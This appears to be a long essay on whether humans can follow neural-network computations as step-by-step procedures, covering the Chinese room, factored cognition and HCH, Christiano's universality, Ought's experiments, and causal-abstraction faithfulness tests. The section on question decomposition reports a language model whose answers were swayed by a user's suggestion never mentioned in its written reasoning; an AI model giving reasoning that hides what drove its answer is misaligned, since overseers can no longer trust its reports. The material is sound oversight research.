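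The homunculus objection does matter for procedures described in human terms. Engineers decided that a certain pattern of voltages stands for 0.7, but nobody decided that an activation of 0.7 means "there is an ear here". Searle raises a similar problem for Marr's account of vision, in which the visual system turns the flat image on the retina into a description of a three-dimensional scene. He asks who reads that description. For a network, a good answer would show how later layers use the number. If only the researcher reads it as "ear", the researcher is filling the role of the homunculus.

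Other philosophers doubt that clever homunculi are always a mistake. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, imagines surgeons discovering intelligent little men between someone's senses and muscles. The little men would explain why the person avoids walking into walls, but not what seeing is, because they see too. Sober compares this to explaining the motion of planets by saying that their atoms move in the same way. That might account for one planet's motion, but explaining what revolving is requires the laws of motion.

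Figdor goes further and argues that the homuncular fallacy is not a fallacy. Scientists often attribute the same capacity to a whole and its parts. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and nobody finds this explanation empty, because the same equations define vibration in both cases. She thinks mathematical models can define mental capacities in the same way. One model of simple decisions describes a person as accumulating evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold. Researchers developed it from human behaviour and later tested it on fruit flies. If such a model fits part of a brain, Figdor sees no reason to deny that the part makes decisions.

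Figdor accepts that an explanation of this kind remains incomplete until someone works out how the part does what it does. A person carrying out the trace needs that detail, because a step such as "Decide whether there is enough evidence" leaves the decision to their judgement. Replacing it with "Add 0.2 for each sign of a dog and stop at 1" removes the need for judgement, provided the trace also says how to find the signs. A precise model can therefore discharge a step even if scientists keep using the word "decide" for it.

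### Searle's Chinese room

The opposite failure is an agent who carries out every step without any unexplained ability but understands nothing of what the steps are about. The best-known example is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which responded to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. The program could give the same answer because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

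Searle knows no Chinese. He imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, a third batch, and rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he returns answers. His argument runs as follows:

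1. A computer program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person who knows no Chinese can follow such rules if they are in a language the person knows.
3. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can distinguish the person's answers from a native speaker's.
4. The person still does not understand Chinese.
5. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
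6. Therefore, running the program is not enough by itself for understanding Chinese.

To support the fourth premise, Searle imagines that he also answers questions about English stories. His Chinese and English answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English. For the fifth premise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his statement that no computer, considered simply as a computer, "has anything the man does not have".

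According to the *systems reply*, the person does not understand Chinese but is only one part of a larger system that does, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system does not understand it either, because nothing in the system is outside the person.

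Searle's answer depends on a form of the homunculus assumption, the idea that if the system had any understanding, the person carrying out its steps would have it too. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) rejected this idea in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He called the person Mr. Hyde and the process in the person's head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone will agree that Mr. Hyde does not understand Chinese, McCarthy wrote, but Dr. Jekyll might, if the process meets certain other conditions. A person who worked through a chess program by hand could likewise play brilliant moves without being able to explain any of them.

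However, the two of them agree about the person. Someone can carry out a complete trace without error and understand nothing of its subject, so running a network by hand successfully is no evidence that the person understands what the network does.

Adding more detail to the trace does not help the person either. Some of Searle's critics proposed a program that imitates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaced the program with water pipes, each connection standing for one synapse, and a man who looks up which valves to turn. The steps now correspond to events in a speaker's brain, but the man learns no Chinese from turning valves. In another variation, the room is inside a robot, and some of the symbols come from its camera while others move its legs. Searle calls himself "the robot's homunculus", but says he has no idea what is going on. Someone working through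 the arithmetic trace of an image classifier would be in much the same position. They would have a long list of numbers and could not tell from the page that the numbers came from a photograph.

However, Searle's argument is about following rules and doesn't cover what the person in the room might learn by studying the rulebook. Someone who noticed that some rules applied only when a certain symbol appeared might begin to work out what those rules were for. Interpretability researchers study networks in this way, and they usually have an advantage over the person in the room because they know what the inputs and outputs mean.

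### Steps that are too rich or too poor

The clever homunculus and the clerk in the Chinese room illustrate a dilemma for anyone who wants a trace to explain a network. A person can understand and carry out the step "Notice that the picture shows a dog", but if the trace is meant to explain how the network recognises dogs, this step relies on the very ability that needs explaining. "Multiply 0.31 by 1.7" doesn't rely on that ability, since a pocket calculator can produce the answer, 0.527. But this step explains little, because the same multiplication could occur in a network that recognises dogs or in one that predicts the price of wheat.

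Whether a step is too rich depends on what one wants to explain. If a network writes captions in French, the step "notice the dog, then write *chien*" helps explain how the network chooses its words, but not how it recognises the dog. If a network's ability to multiply is in question, the step "multiply 0.31 by 1.7" is too rich, and the person would have to break it into operations on single digits.

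The exclusive-or network shows that steps of an intermediate size are possible. Its twelve lines of arithmetic reduce to a short instruction to count the inputs that are 1 and subtract two if the count is two. These steps are discharged, because counting and subtracting do not require anyone to judge whether the inputs differ. They also explain why two ones give the same output as two zeros, which is easy to miss in the arithmetic.

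Recognising a dog is much harder to break into simple steps. One might replace "notice the dog" with "look for fur, a muzzle and two ears". Each of these needs less ability than recognising a whole dog, as Dennett's reply requires, but a person still has to recognise an ear. One could then describe an ear as an arrangement of edges, and an edge as a place where neighbouring points differ sharply in brightness. If one point has a brightness of 0.9 and the next has 0.2, a person can subtract to get 0.7 and compare that with a fixed threshold. Getting from edges back to ears is difficult because ears can be floppy, half hidden or seen from behind. A list of edge patterns that covers them all might be as hard to follow as the original weights.

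A simple test is to give the steps to someone who has the picture only as a sheet of brightness values. If this person can reach the answer, the steps do not depend on eyesight. If the person has to ask what an ear looks like, the step that mentions an ear relies on the reader to recognise one. Such steps may be fine for splitting a task among many human helpers, but they do not explain how a network does the task without human help.

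Passing this test still does not show that the network uses the steps. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), on explainable AI, distinguishes *decomposition*, which divides an ability into simpler functions, from *localization*, which uses evidence to show that something in the system performs each function. In the exclusive-or network, the unit h2 seems to record whether both inputs are 1. If it does, setting it to zero when both inputs are 1 should prevent the subtraction and leave the output at the full count of 2. The arithmetic confirms this, since 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. For a network that recognises dogs, researchers would have to find the part that supposedly detects ears and check that changing its activation affects the later steps as the procedure predicts.

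Such tests do not measure how much ability a step assumes. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) treats a network as a program built from basic operations such as ReLU, and an interpretation as a second program in a more abstract language that people can read. The paper proposes ways to judge whether the second program is a valid interpretation, but it treats what counts as readable as subjective and dependent on the field. A program could therefore match the network well and still include "detect a dog" as a single, unexplained operation.

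*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) states the more ambitious goal of decomposing an entire network into a hierarchy of understandable features and circuits that process information step by step. A hierarchy could avoid the dilemma, because a reader could start with "notice the dog" and look up how the network does that, then how it detects each part, down to the arithmetic. Every rich step would then be explained without assuming a person who can already do it. But this works only if the network has stages that people can describe at each level. It may not, because training adjusts a network according to its outputs, and a network can get those right without an ear detector or anything else that people have a word for.

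### What should replace the inner observer

Demski thinks that critics of the homunculus often move on too quickly. He gives the example of an optical illusion in which a cylinder casts a shadow across a chequerboard. One square looks darker than another, although both are the same shade of grey. The usual explanation is that the brain corrects the colours for the lighting and shows us the result. This seems to put a little person in the head, looking at a corrected picture. It also fails to describe the experience, since people can see the shadow too. But Demski finds the idea of a little person fairly accurate in one respect, because someone who has heard the explanation can believe that the squares match while one still looks darker.

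Removing the little person does not solve the problem. Demski considers a simple model of the mind that only updates probabilities as visual information arrives. This model gets the squares either right or wrong, whereas a person knows the truth and still sees the illusion. He calls the difficulty of finding a better account the "homunculus problem". An account can have this problem because it includes a whole agent as one of its parts, or because it explains every part mechanically and leaves no place for the experience. He distinguishes this from the question of how matter can give rise to consciousness at all. He became interested in the homunculus problem through machine learning and the question of what it would mean for a model such as GPT-3 to convey its experience accurately.

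A trace made entirely of discharged steps contains no observer, so "what did the network see?" has no obvious answer. An account could instead describe which later steps use which values. For example, one activation might represent the colour of a painted square on a board after allowing for shadow, and another might represent the brightness of the same square in the image. If the network uses the first to describe the board and the second to match shades of ink, it can describe two squares as different colours and still choose the same ink for both. The trace would then explain the conflicting answers without an observer inside the network, though it would leave open whether the network experiences anything.

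## Splitting a computation into tasks for human judgement

Asking someone to recognise an ear may be a useful step when dividing work among people, even though it does not explain how a network recognises dogs. *Factored cognition* is the proposal that people can solve a hard intellectual problem by repeatedly breaking it into smaller tasks, until a person can do each one in a few minutes without knowing what the others are for. Helpers may use all their judgement, so the "no ingenuity" condition on effective procedures does not apply, but each helper sees only part of the problem. For example, a helper on a physics problem might receive a piece of algebra and never learn where it came from.

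AI safety researchers took up the idea of splitting a computation into tasks for human judgement because they wanted people to be able to check work too complex for any one person. If a group of helpers could reach a network's answers this way, the record of their questions and replies would be a trace in human terms.

### One question and several helpers

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Ought is a research organisation that has run experiments on factored cognition. In its scheme, each helper has 15 minutes and a sheet with a question, room for sub-questions, and room for a reply. The work could go as follows:

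1. The first helper reads the question and asks, "What is 300 × 5019?"
2. A second helper, who sees only this sub-question, asks a third for 3 × 5019. The third replies 15,057. The second adds two zeros and replies 1,505,700.
3. The first helper asks for 50 × 5019, and another helper replies 250,950.
4. The first helper asks for 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019, receives 1,761,669, and sends this as the answer.

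The first helper had to use judgement to choose a split, because nobody told them to split 351 into 300, 50 and 1. Asking for 351 × 5000 and 351 × 19 would also have worked, since the results, 1,755,000 and 6,669, add up to the same total.

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version of this scheme. He imagined a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named the process *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody could build it, because it has no limit on the number of copies. A practical scheme would give the first helper a budget of questions to divide among the others.

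### Why enough helpers can compute anything

The helpers in the multiplication example could read their questions in full. This isn't possible if the task is to sort a million numbers, so Ought introduces *pointers*, which are numbered labels for material that a helper sees only on request. A helper summarising a novel would see the opening sentences and a label for the rest.

With pointers, a group of helpers can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Each helper receives the machine's current state, one square of its tape, and pointers to the neighbouring squares, does one step, and passes the result on. Because HCH has no limit on the number of helpers, they could run any neural network. A large language model needs about 200 billion operations for one token, so even if each helper did a whole multiplication or addition, one token would require more than twenty times the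 world's population.

This makes it trivially true that a tree of helpers can reproduce a network's outputs. No helper would understand the result, just as Searle didn't understand Chinese in his room, and the record would be an arithmetic trace written by many people. The substantive claim is that the tree can reach the network's answers through steps that each make sense to the helper who takes them.

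Even if every step in a tree is meaningful, there may be no one who understands the whole. Ought notes that the overall computation could therefore go wrong even if every helper acts sensibly on what they see. It suggests giving a helper a pointer to the entire tree, so that the helper could ask others, for example, whether any part of it had searched through more than a million possibilities. However, Ought expects this to be difficult for much the same reasons that solving the original problem in small pieces is difficult.

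### Christiano's universality condition

A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's program with only a modest slowdown. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* looks for a similar property of knowledge. Let C be a computation, such as training a network and running it on a new picture. Let A[C] be a question-answering system that may be somewhat larger than C, such as a tree of helpers who can inspect the network. The method of building A[C] is *universal* if, for every C, A[C] is better informed than C.

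A computation does not usually state beliefs, so someone has to ascribe them to it. If a program outputs 1 for the number 97, and would have output 0 if 97 were not prime, one could say that it believes 97 is prime. One could also infer from a chess program's moves that it expects Black to win a certain line of play. Christiano requires A[C] to do better than the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C, rather than trying to pick out the correct method. A method is unreasonable if it does the difficult computation itself.

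He defines "better informed" from the point of view of an observer. Write E for the observer's expectations, E<sub>A</sub> for those of A[C], and E<sub>C</sub> for those ascribed to C. The condition is that for every bounded quantity X,

E[X | Φ(E<sub>A</sub>, E<sub>C</sub>)] = E[E<sub>A</sub>[X] | Φ(E<sub>A</sub>, E<sub>C</sub>)]

where Φ is any sufficiently simple fact about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, an observer who learns what both of them believe still goes by A[C]. Suppose X is 1 if a picture shows a dog and 0 if it doesn't. The network's expectation is 0.9 and the helpers' is 0.3. If the observer, knowing both figures, would settle on anything above 0.3, the network has picked up on something that the helpers missed.

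Running the network one machine step at a time does not meet this condition. The helpers would get the same 0.9 as the network, but the network might also "believe" that the picture contains a particular curve common in pictures of dogs. Helpers who had only followed machine steps could not tell whether the curve was there.

How hard the condition is to meet depends on how the network reasons. Christiano considers computations that search for a program that predicts known answers well and then apply that program to new questions. In the easiest case, the program makes deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Helpers with access to the training data can check that such a rule predicts the data well, conclude that it is probably true, and follow the same deductions.

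A program that simulates every atom in a room is harder. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. The helpers would need a hypothesis that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people.

Christiano's hardest example is a program that fills in a table of numbers and reads its forecast from one corner. Each row stands for an unlabelled proposition, and each entry is the chance that two propositions are both true. If propositions 1 and 2 together imply proposition 3, the entry for 1 and 2 cannot be larger than the entry for 1 and 3. The program picks the table that satisfies all such constraints and has the largest determinant, a single number computed from all the entries. The helpers might never find the argument for why this should work, or a version they could follow might be much longer than the program.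 They would have to infer from the program's success that the rest of the table is worth reading, and then work out which proposition each row stands for.

Christiano hopes that finding these meanings is not much harder than finding the program, though he calls this part of his discussion speculative. He also calls the definition preliminary and thinks that none of the practical systems he lists would be universal without additional mechanisms. He worries most about opaque computations that simply work. A procedure recovered from such a network would need steps that nobody yet has words for.

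### Experiments with people

Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical problems in relay. Each had ten minutes with the notes and code before handing over to someone new. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The group started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work. This was not a fair comparison with working alone, because the organisers spread the participants across many problems and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. In the longest chain, which had 41 people, one incorrect line of code was still there at the end, probably because the program was too complex for anyone to find the error in ten minutes.

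Ought (2020) tested a more modest use of factored cognition, in which people judged an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim, whether true or false, with simpler claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step, without the review, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and a claim passed only if all of its steps did.

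The researchers collected 2,722 judgements. The table compares judges who saw only the claim, judges who saw the claim with quotations, and judges who each saw one step of the full argument.

| What the judges saw | True claims that passed | False claims that passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
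| One step of the full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is. Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, and Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, to let few false claims through. With another plausible pass mark, accuracy on the full arguments falls to 59 per cent. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited arguments of this size. The results also do not show that the full argument was any better than the quotations alone.

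In one case, the judges accepted a false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations they saw called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made the claim seem likely. The full review showed that the activists were adults, one of them a college graduate, but this evidence was scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and the judges saw about 200 characters from each side. Every judge could understand the step in front of them, but it didn't contain the information they needed.

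### Language models as the helpers

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a language model do the helpers' work. To find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model would ask when each band formed, answer 1996 and 2004, and conclude "yes". In *factored decomposition*, the model answers each sub-question separately, without seeing the original question, and then combines the answers. The researchers compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method, in which the model writes the sub-questions and answers in one text.

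The experiments used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, which is several generations old. One test measured whether the final answer depended on the written steps. The model inserted a mistake into one step, continued from there, and answered again. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The model never mentioned this suggestion in the reasoning that was checked, so a drop in accuracy meant that something outside the written steps had influenced the answer.

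| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion, in percentage points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition made the answer depend more on the written steps but somewhat less accurate. The intermediate method did better than chain of thought on one test and worse on the other. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that they tested only one model on four sets of questions and could not directly observe how it reasoned.

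The improvement is also limited as a trace of the network, because the record shows that the answer came from 1996 and 2004 but not how the network produced those dates. Factored decomposition also changes the system that needs explaining. Its record describes a model answering a question in separate pieces, which doesn't show how the same model answers the whole question at once.

### Byrnes's objection

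Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that a series of reports can replace an expert. He describes understanding as many mental routines that operate in parallel, each responding only to particular patterns. In chess, a position in which the queen may need protection activates one routine, and a position in which a pawn move is worth considering activates another. Thinking about the pawn move brings a new position to mind, which activates other routines. A programmer can rely on the imperfect rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because exceptions, such as file paths, activate other routines.

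Byrnes compares factored cognition to a meeting where each person presents a report and leaves. Suppose a helper confirms that a script will run on a Mac, and someone later adds a line that saves the results to a Windows folder. The first helper would have spotted the problem immediately, but has already left.

Helpers could try to write down everything they have worked out and pass it on, which would still count as splitting up the problem, though not very efficiently. But nobody can list in advance every situation in which they would have objected, and long notes take time to read. In the relay experiment, one participant sometimes needed the full ten minutes just to read the problem and what others had tried.

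Ought describes schemes in which helpers do not have to leave for good. In one, a helper can send a follow-up question to an earlier helper, or at least to someone with that helper's notes. In another, every sheet stays open, and a change to one answer marks the sheets that depend on it for review. The second scheme would catch the problem with the Windows folder if the sheets were linked. If they were not, someone would have to suspect a problem before asking about it, whereas an expert's routines run without prompting.

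The tree could instead ask about every possible problem at every step. With 10,000 things to watch for and 1,000 steps, that is ten million questions, which HCH can handle. But a helper who is asked whether the queen is in danger has to see enough of the board to tell. Christiano wants to restrict what each person sees, because people may behave badly when given arbitrarily complex material, but he acknowledges that people can use some of their know-how only when they see a lot at once.

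Defenders of factored cognition also reply that individuals already think this way, dividing a problem into parts and waiting for an idea about each part to come to mind. All of a helper's own routines are at work during the 15 minutes, so the tree loses only what no single helper can see. Byrnes is only cautiously pessimistic and thinks the approach is worth trying. But neural networks may be a hard case, because a unit can respond to thousands of activations at once. If the overall pattern is what matters, as with the scattered evidence about the activists' ages, a helper who sees a few of those activations may have nothing meaningful to report.

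## Same outputs and same steps: what faithfulness requires

A step can make sense to the person taking it without being a step the network takes. For example, people might agree with a network about every picture of a dog because they look for ears, while the network responds to the grass in the background. To rule this out, researchers compare a trace with the network's internal values as well as its outputs, and they have to decide how closely the trace should match them.

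### Matching outputs and matching layers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the idea that a trained network contains its own explanation, which they call the *ur-explanation*. This is an idealised account of how the network gets from input to output using the structures it learned in training. In their account, an explanation is explanatorily faithful, and not just behaviourally faithful, to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

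They turn this into a condition on layers, requiring the explanation's intermediate activations at each layer to closely match the network's own over a stated set of inputs. They also want the explanation to be "runnable", like a computer program, with stages that someone can locate in the network.

An arithmetic trace meets this condition automatically, but the condition is harder to apply to a recovered procedure. A step in the procedure might produce "the count is two", while a layer produces a list of numbers, so someone has to decide which numbers mean "the count is two" before looking for a match. The procedure might also have three steps while the network has thirty layers. The condition also doesn't specify how close the match has to be.

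### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of how to translate between a complicated system and a simpler description of it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare neural networks to the weather and the economy, where researchers group many small interacting variables into a few large ones. Researchers can measure and change every small variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather. Geiger and colleagues therefore think that claims about a network's structure can face the strictest experimental tests.

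The theory treats the network and the procedure as two *causal models*. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from other variables. A map translates states of the network into values of the procedure's variables.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The procedure checks whether the first two inputs are equal, whether the last two are equal, and then whether those two results are equal. In the network, a pair of units, rather than any single unit, represents whether the first two inputs are equal. The map from the network to the procedure translates this pair as "equal" if both units hold the same number. It translates the network's output as a final answer of 1 if the output is zero or less. The map leaves out four other units because the procedure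 has no variable for them.

A map is not enough by itself. Philosophers once proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states in the right order. A series of arguments convinced many of them that this made the claim trivial. Causal abstraction therefore also requires the two models to agree about what would happen if someone changed a value partway through. Let *i* be a change to the network N, let ω(*i*) be the corresponding change to the procedure P, and let τ be the map. Then for every change in some permitted set,

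τ(Run(N<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(P<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>)

A researcher can change the network, run it and translate the result into the procedure's terms, or translate the change into those terms and run the procedure with it. If the procedure is faithful, both methods give the same result.

### Interchange interventions

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes interchange interventions as the way researchers put these ideas into practice for neural networks. The test works as follows:

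1. Choose a variable in the procedure and the units that supposedly hold it.
2. Run the network on one input, called the *source*, and record the activations of those units.
3. Run the network on another input, called the *base*, but overwrite those units with the recorded activations and let the later layers finish.
4. Make the same swap in the procedure, and compare the two outputs.

Agreement on one pair of inputs is a piece of evidence for the procedure, as *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, puts it. To measure overall agreement, researchers use the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define for a single variable V. In slightly simplified notation,

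IIA(V) = (1/|X|²) × Σ<sub>b,s∈X</sub> 1[P(b, V from s) = κ(N(b, U from s))]

X is the set of inputs, |X| is its size, b and s are the base and the source, and U is the group of units matched with V. The function κ translates the network's output into the procedure's terms, for example by picking the most probable answer. The bracket equals 1 if its two sides are equal and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the proportion of swaps whose results match the procedure's predictions. A million inputs would make a trillion pairs, so researchers usually test a random sample.

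The 2021 paper includes a small network that gives the right outputs and still fails the test. The network should output "true" only if both inputs are 1. One unit computes 0.45 × x1 + 0.05 × x2, the other computes 0.05 × x1 + 0.5 × x2, and the network outputs "true" if their sum is greater than 1. Inputs 1 and 1 give 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05, and no other pair of inputs gives a sum above 1.

The candidate procedure reads x1 from the first unit and x2 from the second, and outputs "true" if both are on. Suppose we run the network on a base input of (0, 1), but replace the first unit's activation with its value from a source input of (1, 0). According to the procedure, x1 is now on from the source and x2 is on from the base, so the output should be "true". But the network adds 0.45 and 0.5 to get 0.95, and outputs "false". It reaches 1.05 in an ordinary run only because each unit also carries a little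 of the other input, which the procedure leaves out.

Each unit allows 16 swaps, and 6 of the 32 fail, so the accuracy is 81.25 per cent. Geiger and colleagues then gave the network a single training step designed to make such swaps succeed. The weights changed slightly and all 32 swaps succeeded, while the answers to the four ordinary inputs stayed the same. The network computes the same function before and after this step, but by this test it carries out the procedure only afterwards.

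A procedure with no steps between input and output has no intermediate variables to swap, so only its outputs can be compared with the network's. Geiger and colleagues can therefore treat purely behavioural tests as a special case of causal abstraction.

### Two procedures for exclusive-or

The exclusive-or network has a unit h1 that holds the number of inputs that are 1, a unit h2 that is 1 only if both are, and the output h1 − 2 × h2. Here are two procedures that it might be carrying out:

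- Procedure B is "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)". It reads "or" from h1, as true if h1 is 1 or more, and "and" from h2.
- Procedure C is "count the ones, and subtract two if both are on". It reads the count from h1 and "both are on" from h2.

Both procedures give the right output for all four inputs, so behavioural faithfulness cannot distinguish them. The next table shows what happens when a researcher copies h2 from the run on (1, 1) into a run on each of the four inputs.

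| Base input | h1 | h2 (copied) | Network | Procedure C | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C matches the network every time. In B, the copied value means "both are on", which makes the output false, so B gives 0 where the network gives −2 or −1. B also fails in the opposite direction when the base is (1, 1) and h2 comes from (1, 0). The network and C both give 2, but B gives 1. Over all 16 pairs, B matches the network on 10 when h2 is copied and on 10 when h1 is copied. C matches on all 16 in both cases.

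Now suppose the researcher asks only whether the network's output is above 0.5, so that −2, −1 and 0 count as "no" and 1 and 2 count as "yes". B now scores 16 out of 16 for both units. Only κ, the rule for reading the output, has changed, so a claim that a procedure is faithful is incomplete without that rule.

One might object that B's failures don't matter. No input makes h1 and h2 both equal 1, so the network outputs −1 only if someone changes its activations. Each activation in the test comes from a real run, but no real run produces them together.

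This objection is reasonable if the trace only has to account for ordinary runs, but weaker if people want to use it to control the network. Suppose the exclusive-or network is part of a larger one, and an engineer wants to switch its output off by forcing h2 to 1. Someone relying on B would expect the later layers to receive 0, but for the input (1, 0) those layers would receive −1, which might cancel a 1 from somewhere else.

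Some wrong procedures fail even when outputs are read coarsely. Geiger and colleagues' small network gave only "true" or "false", and the procedure meant to describe it still failed six swaps.

### What a single score can hide

All of B's failures involve the input (1, 1), which its overall score of 10 out of 16 doesn't show. Among the other three inputs, every swap succeeds, even with an exact reading of the output. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes searching for groups of inputs like these three, on which a procedure is fully faithful, instead of relying on one overall score.

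Such groups also need careful interpretation. Here, the "and" in procedure B is false for all three remaining inputs, so on this group the test would pass a procedure that consisted only of "x1 or x2".

The score also depends on where in the network the researcher makes the swap. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports an example from GPT-2, a small language model. A published procedure describes how GPT-2 completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. Roughly, some components rule out the repeated name, and later ones copy the other name to the output. In a test on three sets of 200 sentence pairs, GPT-2 gave the predicted answer 99.5 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the activations of the components that copy the name, but only 64.5 per cent of the time when they swapped those of the components that rule out a name.

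The lower figure is a better test of whether GPT-2 reaches its answer the way the procedure describes. The higher figure comes from swapping the activations of the components that copy the name, which is not very different from swapping the answer because those components come near the end of the computation. After further training meant to concentrate this ability in fewer components, the lower figure rose to 93.0 per cent and the higher one stayed the same.

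*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory gives no guidance about which swaps to try. The choice is even harder if no unit holds the variable on its own. Suppose another exclusive-or network has units u = h1 + h2 and v = h1 − h2. For the input (1, 0), both u and v are 1. For (1, 1), u is 3 and v is 1. Copying u = 3 into a run on (1, 0) would change both the count and the "both are on" value, because u is their sum.

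The remedy is to convert the activations into the quantities of interest, make the swap there, and convert back. In this example, h1 = (u + v)/2 and h2 = (u − v)/2. Taking h1 = 1 from the base and h2 = 1 from the source gives u = 2 and v = 0, and the network then outputs −1, as the original network did. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an accuracy for such swaps. It also describes perfect agreement as unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks, so researchers report a proportion instead of a pass or fail.

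### Checking steps one at a time and in sequence

Interchange interventions change a network's internal state but compare only the outputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* criticises this because the method does not directly check that the procedure's intermediate results correspond to the network's. The paper proposes four requirements, or *axioms*, that include such a check.

The axioms need a translation in each direction. A function α turns the network's activations into the procedure's terms, for example by reading "both are on" when h2 is 1. A function γ goes the other way and supplies activations for "both are on". The researcher divides the network and the procedure into the same number of parts. For each part, the following must hold for all but a small proportion ε of inputs:

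1. **Prefix equivalence.** Run the procedure from the beginning up to this part. The result equals the translated state of the network at the same point.
2. **Component equivalence.** Translate the network's actual state just before this part and apply only the procedure's next step. The result equals the translated state just after this part.
3. **Prefix replaceability.** Run the procedure from the beginning up to this part, translate the result back into activations, and let the network finish. The network's output does not change.
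4. **Component replaceability.** Replace only this part of the network with the procedure's step. The output again does not change.

If α<sub>i</sub> is the translation after part i, the first axiom is

Pr[α<sub>i</sub>(N<sub>1…i</sub>(x)) = P<sub>1…i</sub>(α<sub>0</sub>(x))] ≥ 1 − ε

for an input x drawn at random from the stated collection.

Checking each step separately is not enough because errors can build up. If a procedure has ten steps, each wrong for a different 5 per cent of inputs, the whole procedure could go wrong for half of all inputs. With twenty such steps, the separate checks would guarantee nothing about the result. The earlier tests of a well-known procedure for modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division, here by 113) resembled the second and fourth axioms but did not cover the first and third.

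Procedure B satisfies all four axioms on the exclusive-or network without error, even with an exact reading of the output. This only requires the researcher to choose γ so that "or" without "and" becomes h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, while "or" with "and" becomes h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Yet B failed 12 of the 32 swaps under the same exact reading. The results differ because the axioms use only states that the procedure reaches on ordinary inputs, while a swap can produce others, such as h1 = 1 with h2 = 1. Satisfying the axioms could be enough for a person who wants to follow ordinary runs, but not for the engineer who wants to force h2 to 1.

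The paper regards its four axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and even an arithmetic trace could pass them.

### A network that checks logical formulas

The paper's main test case is a network that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. A formula is a set of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins two items with "or", such as "x0 or not x2". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. For "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)", one such choice makes x0 true and the other two variables false.

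The researchers generated two million formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable, and used 60 per cent for training. The trained network, a small two-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models), classified 99.76 per cent of the test formulas correctly.

They then recovered a procedure with three steps:

1. Read the formula as a list of clauses.
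2. Try out assignments of true and false to the five variables. There are 32 of them, and each of 34 units in the second layer responds to some combination of assignments that satisfy the formula.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if any of the 34 units is on.

A person could carry out this procedure by hand, although it would be tedious. It is close to the truth-table test.

For the first step, the researchers found no mismatch between the procedure's list of clauses and the list they read from the network's activations. Since a finite test cannot prove that the error rate is zero, they report an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, which here is 0.004 per cent. All of their figures for ε are limits of this kind.

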